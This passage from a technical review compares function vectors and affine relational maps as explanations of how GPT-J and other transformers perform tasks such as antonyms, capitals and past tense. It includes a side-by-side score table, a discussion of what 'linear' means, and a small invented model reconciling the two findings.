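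The researchers also trained the vectors further while keeping the model's weights fixed, and the model did significantly better with one of these vectors added than with four examples in the prompt. This doesn't show that the model forms such a vector itself, because the training may have created it. Both experiments took their vectors from the language part of the model, which is still a transformer, so they extend the finding to a new kind of input more than to a new architecture.

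### Frontier models and harder tasks

The studies covered here extracted function vectors from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and affine maps from models with up to 27 billion. None of these is a frontier model. Companies keep the weights of most frontier models private, so outside researchers cannot apply either method to them. It is unclear whether a much larger model would still concentrate a task in a small share of its heads. The trend within Llama 2 gives little indication, because as the models grew, the vectors worked better but each head contributed less.

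Model size may matter less than the choice of tasks. Todd and colleagues needed tasks that GPT-J could learn from ten examples and that they could score by a single token, so they chose tasks such as antonyms, plurals and capitals. They then used the same kinds of task on Llama 2 70B. They dropped the harder tasks that GPT-J failed, such as finding the alphabetically first word in a list, which Llama 2 13B also failed. Newer models can do far more, so researchers could now test whether function vectors stop working on harder tasks that the model can still do. The poor results for reversing a sequence on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that they sometimes do.

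Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their 47 relations include no physical relations, no logical inference and no questions that combine two facts, such as the capital of the country where a landmark stands. A map for that question would have to go straight from the landmark to the city. If GPT-J first computes the country and then its capital, good maps for the two steps would not guarantee a good map for the whole question. Hernandez and colleagues also record only one correct object per subject, although a fruit can have several colours. They therefore tested the maps only on the model's first choice, and leave for future work whether the maps also reproduce the probabilities of the other answers.

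## Comparing the vector and the map on the same relations

Todd and colleagues took five of their datasets from Hernandez and colleagues, and both groups ran their main experiments on GPT-J, so readers can check whether a relation that suits a function vector also suits an affine map. Several relations suit only one of the two, partly because "linear" can refer to at least four different properties.

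### Four meanings of "linear"

Adding a function vector is a linear operation on one hidden state, but later layers can respond to the result in any way. Summing the vectors for two tasks works only if the model's response to the sum combines its responses to each vector. An affine map describes how the output varies with the subject when the prompt fixes the relation. A successful probe shows that a linear readout can recover an attribute from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

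In GPT-J, a relation can have one of these properties without another. For example, adding the French vector worked fairly well, but the combined vector for translating the last word in a list almost always failed.

Sums of function vectors can also work for relations where the affine map does poorly. The summed vector for naming the company that makes the last product in a list did slightly better than prompting with ten examples, but the affine map from products to companies reproduces only 31 per cent of GPT-J's correct answers.

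The reverse happens with athletes and their sports, a relation that both groups tested on the same data. The map works well for prediction and editing, but the function vector has little effect in zero-shot prompts. When Todd and colleagues decoded this vector directly, the top words were "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis". The vector therefore contains the possible answers but seldom makes GPT-J choose the right one.

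*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) relies more on sums. It trains function vectors further for a set of basic relations, then represents a new relation as a weighted sum of them. To set the weights, it adds each basic vector separately as the model processes one example of the new relation, and uses the probability the model gives to its own prediction. The method also includes an affine transformation trained on 2,430 analogy problems. Because the method involves so much training, good results would not show that the vectors a model forms by itself can be summed this way.

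A probe can succeed where a map based on Jacobians fails. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The second encodes an athlete's sport, but the model's output depends only on the first. A probe can read the sport perfectly, but changing the second number never changes the output, so the derivative with respect to it is zero. Valer and colleagues also trained their probe on randomly permuted hidden states, which shows how well it can score without the right state for each sentence. This control makes a successful probe more convincing, but it cannot show that the model uses the information.

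A map that predicts the right answer for new subjects is itself a linear readout, so a probe with the same weights would also succeed. But training a probe may not find those weights. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted a regression to only eight examples, it did worse than their map.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* presents its probes as finding linear structure that Hernandez and colleagues had reported missing. Both findings can be correct because the two methods have different targets. The probes target the decoder's stored vector for the correct token, while the Jacobian-based map approximates the final hidden state. A hidden state can contain enough information to identify the token even if the model computes its final hidden state nonlinearly.

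### The scores side by side

For three relations, both groups published exact scores on GPT-J. The table is an original comparison that appears in neither paper.

| Relation | Function vector, zero-shot accuracy | Affine map, faithfulness | Affine map, causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

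The columns cannot be compared directly because the word pairs differ. Todd and colleagues had 197 countries and 2,398 antonym pairs, which included nouns, verbs and adjectives. Hernandez and colleagues had 24 countries and 100 adjectives, and GPT-J answered about 16 of the countries and 64 of the adjectives correctly. More obscure words or countries could lower either method's score.

Both groups kept only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when the prompt contains examples, but they used different numbers of examples and different prompts. Todd and colleagues compare the output with the answer in the dataset, whereas faithfulness compares it with GPT-J's own answer. After filtering, those two answers start with the same token, so this apparent difference disappears.

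The larger difference is in what each test requires. In the function vector test, nothing in the prompt indicates the task, and GPT-J has to produce the answer itself after receiving the vector at layer 9. In the faithfulness test, the map replaces all the layers above the subject's state, and it comes from prompts that showed the relation. In the causality test, the prompt shows the relation and GPT-J's upper layers produce the answer, but the target is the answer for a different subject. The maps also take the subject's state from layer 8 for antonyms, layer 3 for capitals and layer 11 for the past tense, which were chosen because they gave the best edits.

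The order within each column is somewhat more informative. The past tense has the highest faithfulness of the three relations but the lowest accuracy with a function vector, and the gap is very large. One explanation is that turning "walk" into "walked" is simple for GPT-J once it has identified the task as past tense, but the vector often fails to trigger this in a bare prompt.

Other results from Todd and colleagues support this explanation. The same vector did much better in most of their ordinary sentences, and zero-shot accuracy improved when they added each head's output at its own layer. Both changes alter only how or where GPT-J receives the signal, not the task. However, the looser scoring may explain part of the gain in sentences, and the two groups used different verbs. A fair test would apply the map and the vector to the same verbs in the same prompts.

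The high score for the past tense map is probably not unique to GPT-J. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested linear approximations on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and on two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The fit was nearly perfect for inflections, such as verb tenses, and for words derived from other words. Errors were much higher for relations of meaning and for encyclopedic facts, especially when a word could have several correct partners. This may partly explain why antonyms score lower than the past tense on GPT-J, since "simple" can pair with either "difficult" or "complex".

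Studies of word offsets, which Xia and Kalita summarise, also found that offsets capture inflections better than derived words, and encyclopedic facts better than relations of meaning. Of the six main tasks, function vectors did worst on the past tense, where one might expect them to do well if they were simply word offsets. This is limited evidence that they differ from word offsets, because Merullo and colleagues also found only weak offsets for the past tense in GPT-J.

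### Opposites without an offset

Suppose that a model represents each word by a vector $x$ and its opposite by $-x$. The map with $W = -I$ and $b = 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then sends every word to its opposite. Applying it twice gives

$$-(-x) = x$$

so the map also leads back to the original word. An offset would have to equal $-2x$, which is different for every word.

The argument from cyclic tasks therefore shows that function vectors are not word offsets, but it does not rule out affine computation. Todd and colleagues call finding an antonym a nonlinear task because no fixed offset can do it. However, a reflection could, and reflections are linear. Similarly, "next day" could be a rotation of the days of the week, like "plus 3" on Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits.

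In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an affine map can send 100 points to any 100 targets unless the points have a special arrangement, so it is easy to find one that gives the right opposites for a fixed list. The score of 0.69 for antonyms is informative because Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map from eight examples and tested it on other adjectives. They do not report how often the map succeeds in both directions for the same pair.

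An affine map can also do worse than an offset, even though an offset is a special case of an affine map. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) tested both on finding word pairs that belong to a given relation. It describes a linear relationship as a weaker assumption than an offset, but the offset model did better on average. A likely reason is that a matrix has many more numbers to estimate from the same examples.

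### How the two findings could fit together

A function vector could tell GPT-J which relation to read, and the computation it triggers could then be nearly affine in the subject. A small invented model shows how this would work. Its state has two numbers, $x$ for the word and $t$ for the task, and its later layers compute

$$\text{output} = (1-t)\,x + 2t$$

Let "big" be 3 and "small" be 1. With $t = 0$, the model repeats its input $x$. Adding the same vector (0, 2) to the state for either word sets $t$ to 2, and the output becomes $-x + 4$. "Big" then gives 1, which is "small", and "small" gives 3, which is "big".

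With $t$ fixed at 2, the output is an affine function of $x$ with $W = -1$ and $b = 4$. The Jacobian method would recover this map exactly. But the full computation is nonlinear because it multiplies $t$ by $x$. This is also why we have to add the vector early. Adding (0, 2) after the model has computed its output has no effect on the answer.

Performing the task twice would return "big" to 3, but adding the vector twice sets $t$ to 4 and gives $-3 \times 3 + 8 = -1$. Sums of vectors may therefore not behave like combinations of tasks, even when each vector triggers its task perfectly.

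In a real transformer, the model's weights would supply the matrix and the vector would only select it. This would explain how a function vector in GPT-J, with 4,096 numbers, could trigger a relational map whose matrix has about 16.8 million. It would also explain how one vector can support maps of rank higher than one, which is the limit for a task vector in Dong and colleagues' simplified transformer. On GPT-J, edits for antonyms worked best with 243 directions of the map's matrix, more than for any other relation.

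An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues is consistent with this account. When they swapped parts between the maps for capitals and largest cities, the constant $b$ largely determined whether a map returned the capital or the largest city. The constant might therefore contain what remains of the task signal after the later layers have transformed it, though no result covered here tests this directly.

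*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a joint test among the studies discussed here. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, and their tasks included capitals and antonyms. They trained a task vector instead of extracting one, adding it to the hidden state and adjusting it to make the correct answer as probable as possible while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Averaged over seven tasks, these trained vectors beat function vectors at every layer and matched or exceeded ordinary in-context learning when added in early layers.

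They then examined how the later layers change the vector. Most of its effect passed through the matrices that attention heads apply to the states they read, and a few heads mattered most. Overall, the later layers acted on the vector almost linearly, rotating vectors added early towards the directions of likely answers and mostly stretching vectors added late.

This result and the claim of Todd and colleagues that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. In the invented model, the vector changes the output for a given word by $t(2 - x)$. This change is proportional to $t$, so the vector's effect is linear, but its size also depends on the word. If the effect were linear and the same for every query, the vector could only add a fixed amount to each possible answer's score, which could not produce opposites in both directions.

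The trained vectors also worked to some extent when added in late layers, where function vectors fail, so that failure does not prove that late layers cannot use any task vector. However, four of the seven tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and making the few possible labels more probable may be enough to help on these. Yang, Cho and colleagues also did not estimate relational maps, so their results show how the output depends on the vector but not on the subject.

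Researchers could test the connection between the vector and the map on GPT-J with existing methods. They could add the capitals vector to the prompt "Q: France A:" and estimate an affine map from the state at "France" to the output. After repeating this for other countries, they could average the maps and compare the result with a map estimated from prompts that contain examples. If the two maps gave similar predictions for new countries, the vector would be triggering much the same readout as the examples do. For the past tense, a poor match would suggest that the vector fails to trigger the usual readout. A good match with low accuracy would suggest another problem, such as a vector too weak to make the right verb form the top prediction.
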